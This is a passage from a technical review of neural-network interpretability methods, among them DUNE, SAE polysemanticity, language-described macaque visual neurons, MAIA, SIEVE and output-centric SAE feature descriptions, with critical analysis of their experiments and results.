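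The only baseline scored was NeuronScope without the revisions, so the experiment doesn't show that splitting an explanation into several meanings improves it. Liu and colleagues also compare their descriptions with those of an earlier method, but only through examples.

In these examples, the separate meanings are often closely related. The earlier method described one Llama neuron as responding to certain US cities, such as Corvallis and Rolla, especially near mentions of a university. NeuronScope listed three meanings for the same neuron: the word "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions or events, and town names worldwide. These meanings overlap, so the neuron may have one meaning that NeuronScope described at three levels of generality.

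For another neuron, three of the six entries in the final list concerned "#" symbols or the start of a code comment, and two concerned faulty or unfinished code. Because of such overlap, the number of unrelated meanings is probably lower than NeuronScope's average counts of about five meanings per neuron for Llama and a little over two for the other two models.

### DUNE: splitting a unit without changing the network

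Even when a unit has several descriptions, a search that maximises its activation can still return only one of its meanings. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits the unit into subunits that a researcher can search separately. It relies on the assumption that different meanings reach the unit through different units in the previous layer.

Suppose the cat-and-car unit receives input from three earlier units, which detect fur, wheels and edges, with weights of 2, 2 and 1. A cat activates them at 3, 0 and 1, and a car at 0, 3 and 1. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives the earlier units' contributions:

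| Image | Fur | Wheels | Edges | Unit's activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Car | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |

The unit's activation is the same for both images, but the contributions that produce it differ. DUNE collects the image positions where a unit is most active, computes the contributions at each one and rescales them so that only their proportions matter. It then clusters them with an algorithm that sets the number of clusters from the data, whereas PRISM always uses five.

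Each cluster becomes a subunit. If an earlier unit contributes clearly more to one cluster than to the others, that cluster's subunit receives the earlier unit's whole weight. Otherwise the subunits share the weight equally. In the example, the cat subunit has weights of 2, 0 and 0.5, and the car subunit has 0, 2 and 0.5. On the cat image their activations are 6.5 and 0.5, which add up to the original 7.

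The sum is exact for every image, because the subunits' weights always add up to the original weights. An SAE only approximates the activations it replaces, so putting its output back into the network usually changes the network's behaviour. Bağcı and colleagues compared the two approaches on the last layer of a DINOv2 vision model:

| Units | Similarity of top images | Prediction from one concept | Classification accuracy |
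|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% |
| DUNE subunits | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

Each of the two SAEs in the table scored best among the SAEs on one of the two middle columns. The similarity score uses DINOv2's activations to compare the 100 images that most activate a unit. This may favour DUNE, which forms its clusters from activations only one layer earlier. In a separate comparison, three AI models judged which units had the more coherent top images. They ranked DUNE second of 12 methods, behind an older technique that reproduced the layer's activations much less accurately.

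The prediction score is more informative because it covers all levels of activation. It is the correlation, as a percentage, between a unit's activation on new images and a prediction based on a single concept. DUNE's subunits scored more than three times as high as the original neurons, but with a correlation of 0.34, a single concept still accounts for only about 12% of the variation in a subunit's activation.

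The subunits also seem to have separate effects in the network. Bağcı and colleagues applied DUNE to a captioning model and suppressed the subunits that contributed most to the model representing an object, such as a cake, as present. At several removal rates for that object, the captions kept more of the other objects than they did when the original neurons or SAE features were suppressed.

DUNE can still miss a meaning that is absent from its images or that activates the unit only weakly, because it starts from the strongest activations. It currently works only on certain types of layer. The subunits' activations can also be negative, so a search for inputs that strongly activate one subunit may find some that don't activate the original unit. For example, an image could activate the cat subunit at 10 and the car subunit at −10, which would leave the original unit at 0.

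### Raw channels and SAE features in Stable Diffusion

SAEs replace the original units with a learned set of features. If each feature responds to a narrower range of inputs, searching for those inputs should give clearer results. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski tested this in one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. They searched for images that activated either a single channel in that layer or a single feature of an SAE trained on it.

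Their method, latent visualization by optimization (LVO), uses gradient ascent to adjust the compressed image that the generator works on, then expands the result into pixels. Because the same unit can behave differently at different stages of denoising, LVO finds up to three steps at which the unit is most often among the strongest in its layer and runs a separate search for each.

The search can also add the amount of noise that the generator expects at the chosen step. If $z$ is the compressed image and $\epsilon$ is fresh random noise, the generator receives

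$$z_{\text{noise}} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 when step $t$ requires little noise. This made some images clearer and others worse, so Szokalski and Modrzejewski tried both settings and kept the better result for each unit.

Each search starts from an image made by steering, which means artificially strengthening the unit while the generator produces a picture. They describe four units in detail:

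| Unit | What the search produced | Highest activation | Normal activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 25 | A mixture of eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur | 14.3 | 3 to 5 |
| Channel 1214 | Butterfly shapes at one step, noise at the others | 11.7 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| SAE feature 9984 | Strokes running from top left to bottom right | 10.6 | at most 3 to 4 |
| SAE feature 10331 | A human figure at two of three steps | 6.7 | not reported |

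The dataset images that activate feature 9984 share no object or texture, and a person would not easily see what they have in common. The optimised images showed diagonal strokes for every random start and at every step, and after seeing them a viewer can recognise the same diagonal arrangement in the dataset images. A method that groups inputs by content, as PRISM does with text, would probably sort these images into several clusters and describe the feature as having several unrelated meanings.

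The diagonal seems to have appeared during the search and probably did not come from the starting image, since steering feature 9984 produced grey-beige strokes with no consistent diagonal structure. Flipping the dataset images left to right would be a simple way to test whether the feature responds to the diagonal, and would make the case stronger. The flip reverses the diagonal but keeps every object, so the feature's activation should fall sharply if the diagonal matters.

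Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute the poor images for the two channels to "adversarial maxima", patterns that activate a unit strongly without resembling what normally activates it. They point out that the channels' activations were far above the normal range, so the search did find strong activation. But feature 9984 also reached about three times its normal maximum, and they accept its images as meaningful, so unusually high activation can't be used to tell spurious images from meaningful ones.

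The comparison gives some support to SAEs, but it doesn't isolate their effect. Szokalski and Modrzejewski tuned the settings for the channels and the features separately, by eye:

| Setting | Raw channels | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of steering for the starting image | 50 | 500 |
| Penalty on differences between neighbouring values | 0.5 | 0 |
| Smoothing of the gradient | 0.5 | 0 |
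| Penalty for an unusual mean or spread of values | 0 | 0.5 |

Separate tuning makes sense because settings chosen for one kind of unit might spoil the images for the other. But the settings can also change what an image appears to show. For one SAE feature, stronger random shifts and rotations changed the images from a muddy texture to clear cables. Cables also appeared in that feature's dataset images, which suggests that the change was an improvement. Still, choosing settings for clarity tends to produce clear images whether or not they are more faithful.

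Both kinds of search also depended on the starting image. Every channel and feature tested in that comparison produced noise when the search started from random noise. Some of the difference between channels and features could therefore come from how well steering worked on each.

The evaluation was entirely visual. Besides the two features in the table, Szokalski and Modrzejewski show four others, which produced cables, roses, foam and an inward perspective. They say that many SAE features gave clear images but don't report how many failed.

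Channel 25 may also have only one meaning. All of its dataset images showed animals, including dogs, cats and bears. Szokalski and Modrzejewski take the lack of a single species as a sign that the channel is polysemantic, but "animal" is one concept, just as "ball" is for the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to many kinds of ball. Their evidence better supports the finding that optimised images of SAE features were easier to read in the cases shown. Zhou and colleagues found a similar difference between neurons and transcoder features in DINOv3, with a larger sample.

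### SAE features with several meanings

SAEs reduce the mixing of meanings but do not remove it. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) measured how often four parts of speech share the same units in Gemma 2 2B. They listed the 80 units with the highest average activation for each part of speech, then divided the number of units in all four lists by the number in at least one. The result was about 38% for the model's own neurons, about 18% for an SAE with roughly 16,000 features, and lower still for an SAE with about 65,000.

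Some of the remaining overlap may be harmless. A feature that responds to sport could be active on the noun "goal" and the verb "score" and still have one meaning. The test shows that a feature is active across several of the chosen categories, which matters only if those categories correctly divide what the feature detects.

A shared unit may behave differently for each category, so Fereidouni and colleagues also measured how far apart its activations are for different categories. Their score is 0 if the activations are distributed identically for every category and 1 if they never overlap. For parts of speech, it was 0.343 for the neurons, 0.539 for the smaller SAE and 0.600 for the larger one. But a unit that is active for only one category automatically scores 1. This favours SAEs, because a feature that is rarely active may be active for only one category by chance.

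A similar ambiguity arises when researchers match SAE features to human labels for images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives the example of a feature that matches the labels "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat". The feature may represent only "yellow", with other features representing the parts of the body, but it may look polysemantic because it matches three labels.

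Theory also suggests that some SAE features will mix meanings. An SAE has to reproduce a layer's activations accurately while using few features at a time. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) proves for a simplified model that combining concepts that often occur together can be the best way to do this.

Suppose an SAE has only two features to represent three concepts, and the data consists of 100 images:

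| Images | Number |
|---|---|
| Boat and sea | 30 |
| Boat without sea | 10 |
| Sea without boat | 20 |
| Car | 40 |

With one feature for boats and one for cars, the SAE leaves out the sea in 50 images, which makes 50 errors. With one for the sea and one for cars, it leaves out 40 boats. If the boat feature is instead active whenever there is a boat but represents both a boat and the sea, the SAE wrongly adds the sea to 10 images and leaves it out of 20, for 30 errors in total. This combined feature causes fewer errors than a feature for boats alone whenever more than half the boats appear with the sea.

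A larger SAE could have a separate feature for each concept, but training would still push it towards combining them. Separate features for boat and sea would both have to be active in 30 of the images, where the combined feature uses only one, and training penalises having more features active. The simplified model assumes that the concepts' directions are at right angles and that each concept is either present or absent, so we can't use it to estimate how many features in a real SAE are mixtures.

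This kind of mixing is harder to notice than a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. The images that most activate the combined feature would probably show boats at sea, and a person would see nothing odd about them. An automatic coherence rating of the images would not reveal the problem either.

Mencattini and colleagues argue that common measures of interpretability fail to track mixed meanings. They compared pairs of real SAEs in which one reproduced activations more accurately or used fewer active features, and was no worse on the other count. They say their theory implies that the better-performing SAE should mix meanings more. A widely used score based on a language model's judgements ranked the pairs the opposite way 89% of the time.

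This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the theorem concerns the best possible SAE at each level of accuracy and sparsity, and two trained SAEs need not follow the same order. Fereidouni and colleagues found that larger SAEs mix fewer meanings. If one SAE in a pair is better because it has a larger dictionary, it might also mix fewer meanings, and the language model's score could be right.

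A researcher can check more directly by separating concepts that usually appear together. For the boat feature, they could measure its activation on boats in a dry dock and on empty sea.

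## Can words describe what a visual neuron prefers? The monkey cortex experiment

The strongest evidence that words can often describe what a unit prefers comes from biological neurons. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used AI models to write a short description of what activates each of 643 neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. Of these, 438 were in V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, and 205 were in V4, a mid-level area whose neurons respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture. An image generator then made new pictures from each description. For 96% of the neurons in each area, the best of these pictures was predicted to activate the neuron more strongly than 95% of natural photographs.

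Similar methods have had more uneven results on artificial networks. They do well in late layers, where many units respond to objects or their parts, but often do badly in earlier layers. It is usually unclear whether the words or the image generator caused the failures.

### From photographs to words and back

Recording a neuron's response to a million photographs would take far too long. Lad and colleagues instead used a digital twin of each area, a network that learned from recordings of monkeys viewing natural images and predicts how strongly each neuron will respond to any new image. For each neuron, the procedure has six steps:

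1. The twin predicts the neuron's response to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and the software keeps the 15 with the highest predicted responses.
2. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a language model that accepts images, writes a long caption for each photograph, covering colours, textures, angles and proportions.
3. Gemini receives the captions and writes one paragraph, the hypothesis, about what activates the neuron. The paragraph also covers which properties can vary, and the approximate size and position of the important feature.
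4. Gemini turns the hypothesis into 15 prompts, and the image generator Imagen 4.0 draws one picture from each.
5. The software tries each picture at many rotations, with small shifts and changes of size, and keeps the version with the highest predicted response.
6. The software ranks the neuron's best picture against the 1.2 million photographs.

Gemini writes the hypothesis once and does not revise it after the test. It works from captions because language models are better at finding what is common to 15 texts than to 15 images, especially when the images share an angle or an outline rather than an object. To check that the captions kept enough detail, Lad and colleagues had Imagen generate pictures from the captions of photographs alone. These pictures were much more similar to the original photographs than to unrelated ones.

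For one V4 neuron, the hypothesis described a prominent, high-contrast feature resembling an eye. Imagen generated round, glossy shapes with bright highlights, surrounded by skin-like textures, and the predicted responses were very high. But the images did not fully reflect the neuron's insensitivity to background colour.

Many neurons also fire steadily when no preferred image is shown, and some images reduce this firing. For these neurons, Lad and colleagues repeated the procedure with the 15 photographs that had the lowest predicted responses. The table shows how many neurons reached each threshold. The last column gives comparison results for random photographs with the same rotations, shifts and changes of size.

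| Area and goal | Neurons | Threshold | Pictures from descriptions | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, activate | 205 | Top 5% | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| | | Top 1% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V1, activate | 438 | Top 5% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| | | Top 1% | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V4, suppress | 166 | Bottom 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| | | Bottom 1% | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, suppress | 343 | Bottom 5% | 56.6% | 23.5% |
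| | | Bottom 1% | 47.8% | 4.0% |

The last column makes the descriptions look somewhat better than they are, because each neuron's result comes from the best of 15 pictures. With 15 random photographs, the chance that at least one is in the neuron's top 5% is $1 - 0.95^{15}$, or about 54%, even without rotating or resizing any. The reported 8.8% and 8.1% are far too low for a best-of-15 comparison, so they are probably the figures for a typical random photograph.

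The conclusion about activation still holds after this correction. Fifteen unadjusted random photographs would include one from the top 1% only about 14% of the time. Rotating and resizing them would raise that figure, but the pictures from descriptions succeeded for more than 80% of neurons in both areas.

The correction matters more for suppression in V1, where the 56.6% success rate is hardly better than 54%. Some descriptions clearly work, since 47.8% of the neurons reached the bottom 1%. Loosening the threshold to the bottom 10% raises the rate only to 59.5%, which suggests that a suppressing description in V1 either works very well or fails completely.

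### What the descriptions leave out

The angle of an edge or stripe is one of the main things that determine whether a V1 neuron responds. Imagen can't reliably draw an edge at the angle a neuron prefers, so the software tried rotations through the full circle and used the twin's predictions to choose the best one. If one neuron responds to edges at 20 degrees and another to edges at 110 degrees, the description "a sharp dark edge on a light background" could pass the test for both, even though it leaves out the difference between them.

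Swapping descriptions between neurons, as Kopf and colleagues did for PRISM, would be a better control than random photographs, which can't reveal this problem. If one V1 neuron's description worked almost as well for the others, the high success rate would mostly reflect what V1 neurons have in common. Swapping would also show whether Imagen's pictures, whatever they depict, tend to activate neurons more than photographs do.

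Lad and colleagues tested whether the descriptions preserve the differences between neurons, using representational similarity analysis. They first measured how similar each pair of neurons was by comparing the predicted activity of all the neurons in response to each one's top photographs. They then measured the similarity of the same pairs in other ways, such as by comparing their descriptions, and calculated how well each new set of similarities correlated with the first. A correlation of 1 would mean that the new set preserved the pattern perfectly.

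| Basis for comparing neurons | V4 | V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Captions of their top photographs | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Their descriptions | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Predicted responses to pictures made from the descriptions | 0.49 | 0.25 |

All these correlations are far above chance, so the descriptions distinguish between neurons to some extent. But the full loop preserved the pattern much less well in V1 (0.25) than in V4 (0.49).

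The correlation in V1 fell from 0.51 to 0.23 when Gemini condensed the captions into a description, before Imagen generated any images. Lad and colleagues suggest that image generators have trouble drawing the features that V1 neurons respond to, but that can't explain this earlier drop. The language model that compared the texts may also have lowered the correlation, for example by treating "tilted 30 degrees" and "tilted 60 degrees" as nearly the same.

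Lad and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak suppression in V1 and accept that their experiments can't separate them. An image can fail to match a neuron's preference in many ways, and one description may not cover them all. Language may be too imprecise to specify angles and stripe widths, or current models may be unable to draw them. But the last two explanations don't easily account for the gap between suppression and activation. As Lad and colleagues point out, many images suppress a neuron, so an imprecise drawing should still work, while activating it requires a closer match. If imprecise drawing were the main problem, activation should have suffered more than suppression.

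### What a predicted response in the top 5% means

No monkey saw the generated pictures, so all the success rates depend on the twins' predictions. Earlier experiments in live animals confirmed the predictions of similar twins, which is some reassurance. Lad and colleagues also kept only the neurons that the twins predicted well, 84% of those recorded in V1 and 52% in V4. The excluded V4 neurons might also be harder to describe.

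Gemini, Imagen and the twins also share a bias towards images like those in ImageNet. A feature that is common in those images is likely to be easy to caption, draw and recognise. The random photographs went through the same twins and did much worse, so this bias can't explain the whole result. Lad and colleagues accept that the success rates might not hold for other kinds of image, such as scientific images or art.

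Reaching the top 5% is also a fairly lenient test. A picture could pass even if nearly 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs had higher predicted responses, while the description was based on the top 15. A description could therefore capture part of what a neuron prefers but miss the detail that separates a good image from the best ones.

The test also doesn't check whether a description is complete. A description that covered only one of several things a neuron responds to would still pass. The result is therefore good evidence that a paragraph can usually specify something that strongly activates a neuron, but much weaker evidence that the paragraph covers everything the neuron responds to.

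### MAIA: descriptions of early and late layers

The experiment on monkey neurons builds on earlier work with artificial networks. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, a system in which the language model GPT-4V runs experiments on a unit. It can look up the 15 ImageNet photographs that most activate the unit, generate images from prompts, edit them and measure the unit's activation on the results. If a unit seems to respond to bowties, for example, MAIA can replace the bowtie in a picture with a plain shirt and see whether the activation falls. Unlike the procedure for monkey neurons, MAIA can revise its hypothesis after each experiment.

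Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 units from each of three vision models. For each description, another language model chose seven prompts that should activate the unit and seven that should not, from a pool that also included prompts based on other methods' descriptions. The image generator DALL-E 3 then generated images from the chosen prompts. Eight interpretability researchers used the same tools as MAIA to describe a quarter of the units. The table gives the average activations for units in ResNet-152, a classifier.

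| Part of the network | MAIA: should activate | MAIA: should not | Experts: should activate | Experts: should not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 7.28 | 3.53 | 7.83 | 3.16 |
| Block 1 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Block 2 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Block 3 | 1.28 | 0.70 | 2.59 | 0.58 |
| Block 4 | 7.10 | 1.74 | 7.89 | 1.99 |

In blocks 1 and 2, pictures that should have activated the units barely activated them more than the other pictures did, and with the experts' descriptions they activated them slightly less. The first block of CLIP's image encoder showed the same pattern. MAIA's descriptions were about as good as the experts' there mainly because neither worked. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) similarly warns that when systems explain larger parts of language models, apparent agreement with human explanations can hide problems.

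Units in these blocks may respond to things that words can't describe, but there are other explanations. The experts described only about four units in block 1. A unit that detects a common texture or edge may also respond to almost any picture, including one meant to be irrelevant, such as a red bus. A correct description would then fail the test. The method also worked well for the very first layer, whose units usually detect simple edges and colours, so it doesn't always fail on low-level features.

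The image generator also affected the results. When MAIA used DALL-E 3 instead of the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 for its own experiments, activation on pictures that should activate the unit rose from 3.56 to 4.64 for ResNet-152 and from 3.62 to 4.34 for CLIP. It fell slightly for the third model, DINO. Some of MAIA's failures therefore came from the image generator rather than the limits of language.

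Other problems came from how MAIA drew its conclusions. In one case, it generated a single underwater picture that activated a unit more than any of the top photographs. It then gave a description that fitted this picture and stopped experimenting, without checking whether the unit responded to something more general.

Rott Shaham and colleagues also tested MAIA on 85 artificial units whose meanings they had chosen, such as "stripes" or "trains or instruments". Crowd workers judged MAIA's description closer to the true meaning than an expert's in 53% of comparisons. But a text-guided object detector supplied the units' activations, so every unit had a verbal description from the start. The test therefore left out the features most likely to be hard to describe in words. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the detector couldn't imitate units that detect edges or the wheel-and-spoke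 pattern that flower petals and bicycle wheels share.

### Describe-and-Dissect: what captions miss

Describe-and-Dissect, the method in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), also describes images in words before looking for a pattern. One model captions the images that most activate a unit, along with crops of their most active regions. A language model reduces the captions to five candidate descriptions. Stable Diffusion then generates ten pictures for each candidate, and the method selects a description based on how strongly its pictures activate the unit and how closely they resemble the original images.

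Crowd workers rated how well the descriptions fitted each unit's top ten images. For the classifier ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect averaged 4.15 out of 5, and the next-best method averaged 3.67. In a smaller test that compared layers, it averaged 3.54 in the first layer and at least 4.00 in the other three. Choosing between candidate descriptions by generating pictures raised the ratings in the later layers but made no difference in the first. Bai and colleagues suggest that the first-layer candidates may have been too similar for the choice to matter. Alternatively, Stable Diffusion's pictures may not have shown the differences between them.

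These ratings show whether a description fits the top images, which is an easier test than predicting the unit's activation. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) adds that crowd workers may favour simple descriptions over complex ones that require specialist knowledge. Workers might therefore give "striped objects" a 4 even if the unit responds only to thin stripes at a steep angle.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably can't detect purely visual properties such as contrast or spatial arrangement, because it relies entirely on captions. Their examples of failures suggest that the problem is more practical than fundamental. One unit seemed to respond to line patterns, but the lines were part of natural scenes, and the method missed them. Another seemed to respond to animals' ears, but the method gave a vaguer description that mentioned resting. In both cases, a person looking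 at the images could find suitable words.

### Select, Hypothesize and Verify: discarding weak descriptions

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, March 2026) introduces SIEVE, a method that tests each description and discards those that fail. SIEVE first selects units with a clear preference, keeping only those whose 99th-percentile activation is much higher than their median, usually at least ten times as high. It then groups each unit's top 20 images into clusters and uses CLIP to choose two descriptions per cluster from a fixed list. An image generator draws pictures from each description.

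The score is the activation rate, the proportion of these pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary photographs do. For one unit, "curly dense coat" scored 98%, while a description involving small round whiskers scored only 26%. CLIP had proposed both descriptions from the unit's top images, so the test revealed a mistake that was not apparent from those images alone.

On ResNet-50, SIEVE's average activation rate was 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for the best earlier method and 51.5% for Describe-and-Dissect. Much of this lead comes from discarding weak descriptions before calculating the average. If four descriptions had rates of 90%, 80%, 40% and 30%, their average would be 60%. Removing the two lowest would raise the average to 85% without improving any description.

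Without this step, SIEVE averaged 72.9%, still well above the earlier methods, but this average leaves out the units that SIEVE had already excluded. Discarding bad descriptions helps anyone who needs reliable ones, but it also means that a high average is weak evidence of how many units words can describe.

Ji and colleagues measured activation rates only in the penultimate layer, because earlier research had found its units easier to interpret. In the final layer, they compared the descriptions with the class names, and SIEVE did about as well as the best earlier method. SIEVE's activation rate was about 84% for classifiers of everyday scenes but 75% for a classifier of satellite images, where the earlier methods' rates also fell. The generator's pictures looked quite different from real aerial views, so a correct description such as "farmland" could score badly because the generator drew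 the field from the ground.

### Which features resist words

The features that are hard to describe in words usually concern how an image is arranged rather than what it shows. Examples include exact angles, stripe width, contrast, patterns that unrelated objects share, and the diagonal composition that one SAE feature in Stable Diffusion responds to. The results for V4 and the late layers of classifiers suggest that objects, materials and colours are much easier to describe.

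But people can name most of the difficult features once they notice them. "Wheel-and-spoke pattern" and "diagonal strokes" are good descriptions, even if a caption of a bicycle or a landscape would rarely include them. The main obstacle in these cases is finding the right words.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) found that descriptions became more accurate, typically by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, when the model writing them was also given heatmaps of the studied model's attention. However, when Bai and colleagues replaced their captioning model with its successor, the newer model missed some simple visual features that the old one had caught.

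Exact angles and stripe widths are harder to put into everyday language, but numbers can specify them precisely. Neuroscientists describe many V1 neurons with a Gabor function, which represents a patch of stripes that fades towards its edges. A simple version is

$$g(x,y) = e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma^2}\cos\big(2\pi f(x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta) + \phi\big)$$

where $\sigma$ sets the size of the patch, $f$ the number of stripes per unit of distance, $\theta$ their angle, and $\phi$ whether the centre is light or dark. With two more numbers for the patch's position, this describes the neuron's preference far better than a paragraph could. A feature can therefore resist everyday words without being complicated.

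The best candidates for non-verbal features have neither a familiar name nor a simple formula. An example might be a unit that responds to one irregular texture but not to others that people would describe the same way. DEXTER's failure on a DINOv3 feature is poor evidence for non-verbal features, since that feature appeared to represent wings.

### Separating missing words from a weak generator

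Researchers can test a description without an image generator by asking people to use it. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, did this with groups of images that neural networks had formed without labels. People saw examples from a group, then chose which of two new images belonged to it. Their accuracy measures whether people can learn the pattern. Other people did the same task with a short description instead of examples, which measures whether words can replace the examples.

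People could learn many groups that didn't correspond well to any ImageNet class. For the groups from one network that matched ImageNet classes least well, people chose correctly 89.8% of the time when the wrong answer was a random image. Accuracy fell to 56.8%, close to chance, when the wrong answer came from the most similar group. If people can't learn such a fine distinction from examples, we can infer little about language when a description fails to convey it.

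Rott Shaham and colleagues ran a version of the second half of this test for MAIA. People read a description and chose which of four sets of real photographs strongly activated the unit, so chance accuracy was 25%. With MAIA's descriptions, they were right 79% of the time for ResNet-152, 65% for CLIP and 67% for DINO. With the experts' descriptions, the figures were 85%, 70% and 81%. The experts found better words than MAIA did, most clearly for DINO. But nobody took the test with example images in place of a description, and the published results don't separate early layers from late ones.

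A fuller study could run three tests on each unit. People would predict its activation on new photographs, first from examples and then, with different people, from a description. A generator would also draw pictures from the same description. The pattern of results would suggest where the problem lies:

| Prediction from examples | Prediction from the description | Generated pictures activate the unit | Likely explanation |
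|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Yes | The words are adequate |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | No | The generator can't draw what the words describe |
| Succeeds | Fails | No | The description misses something |
| Succeeds | Fails | Yes | The generator adds something the words don't mention |
| Fails | Fails | No | People can't see a consistent pattern |

The third result wouldn't prove that no suitable words exist, because someone else might find them. The researchers would need to set a maximum length for descriptions, since a long enough text could list the value of every pixel. They could then ask many people to write descriptions and let them revise after seeing which predictions failed. If people could still predict the unit's activation from examples but not from any of the descriptions, that would be good evidence of a non-verbal feature.

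The generator needs to be tested separately from the prompt. For a V1 neuron, a short program can draw stripes at any angle and width, so the researchers could test a numerical description without Imagen. For features with no formula, they could steer the generator directly with the unit's activation, as EnergyDPS does. If steering produced pictures that activated the unit and looked like its top photographs, that would indicate that the generator can draw the feature and that the problem is the prompt or how the generator responded to it.

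## Describing features without searching for inputs

Even if a search over text prompts found the best activating input for every feature, those inputs would show only what activates each feature. They wouldn't show how the feature affects what the language model writes next.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* that a description should cover both the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the model's output. They propose two ways to measure that effect without finding inputs that activate the feature.

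### From bidding to war

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' main example is a feature whose top-activating texts include "triumphs on the financial side" and "a full out bidding war". Given texts like these, a language model described the feature as related to bidding and offers in a competitive context. But the tokens that the feature promotes most are "war", "War", "WAR" and the words for war in Russian and Spanish. The researchers conclude that the feature promotes the concept of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "culture war".

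Someone who trusted the first description and amplified the feature to get text about auctions would probably get text about war. A closer look at the inputs might have helped, since two of the five published texts contain "war" or "wars". But the inputs alone can't show whether the feature responds to the word or helps the model produce it.

The two sides can differ because an SAE feature has two directions. If $h$ is the layer's activation vector, feature $i$ has the activation

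$$z_i = f(e_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

and contributes $z_i d_i$ to the rebuilt vector. The encoder direction $e_i$ determines when the feature is active, and the decoder direction $d_i$ determines what it adds. Training links the two, because the SAE has to rebuild the vector it reads, but they need not be equal. Later layers can also turn a direction that represents one concept into a prediction about another.

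### Two ways to measure the effect on output

The first method, VocabProj, uses the last step of a language model's computation. The model multiplies its final vector by a matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. VocabProj applies the same step directly to the feature's direction $v$:

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling before this step. The feature promotes the tokens with the highest entries in $w$ and suppresses those with the lowest. GPT-4o mini receives the top and bottom 50 tokens and writes a description of the feature.

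Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens that are initially equally likely, and adding the feature changes the logit of "war" by 3, "offer" by 1 and "tea" by −2. Each token's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its logit, so "war" rises from 33% to about 88%, "offer" falls to 12% and "tea" falls to less than 1%.

VocabProj ignores every layer between the feature and the output. The second method, TokenChange, includes them:

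1. The software runs 32 random text excerpts of 32 tokens each through the model and records the logits at every position.
2. It fixes the feature's activation at a high value and runs the same excerpts again.
3. It averages each token's change in logit over all positions and excerpts.
4. GPT-4o mini describes the feature from the 20 tokens at each end of the list.

TokenChange measures a causal effect, but averaging over excerpts can hide differences between contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which the effect of steering varied with the input and sometimes went against the intended direction. If a feature promotes a word in half the excerpts and suppresses it equally in the rest, the average effect on that word will be zero.

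VocabProj and TokenChange both take little computation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that, for all the features in one set of Gemma 2 2B layers, finding top-activating examples takes about 140 times as much computation as VocabProj and 390 times as much as TokenChange. The estimate already spreads the computation for scanning the dataset over all the features.

### Testing both sides

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these methods with MaxAct, the usual practice of describing a feature from its top-activating texts. Their input test is similar to PRISM's, except that a language model writes both sets of texts, five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more strongly on average.

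For the output test, the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the feature's activation fixed at four different strengths. The experimenters do the same with two randomly chosen features. A judge model then picks which of the three sets of texts matches the description, so guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed each test, with the input score first. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer adds to, and MLP layers are the parts of the model that contain its neurons.

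| Evidence for the description | Gemma 2 2B, residual-stream SAEs | Gemma 2 2B, MLP SAEs | Llama 3.1 8B, residual-stream SAEs | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All three kinds of evidence | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
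| All three descriptions joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

MaxAct beat both output methods, VocabProj and TokenChange, on every input test. The output methods usually did better on the output test, but for the Llama SAE features, MaxAct beat VocabProj and tied with TokenChange. On Gemma's MLP features, MaxAct and VocabProj were both only slightly better than guessing.

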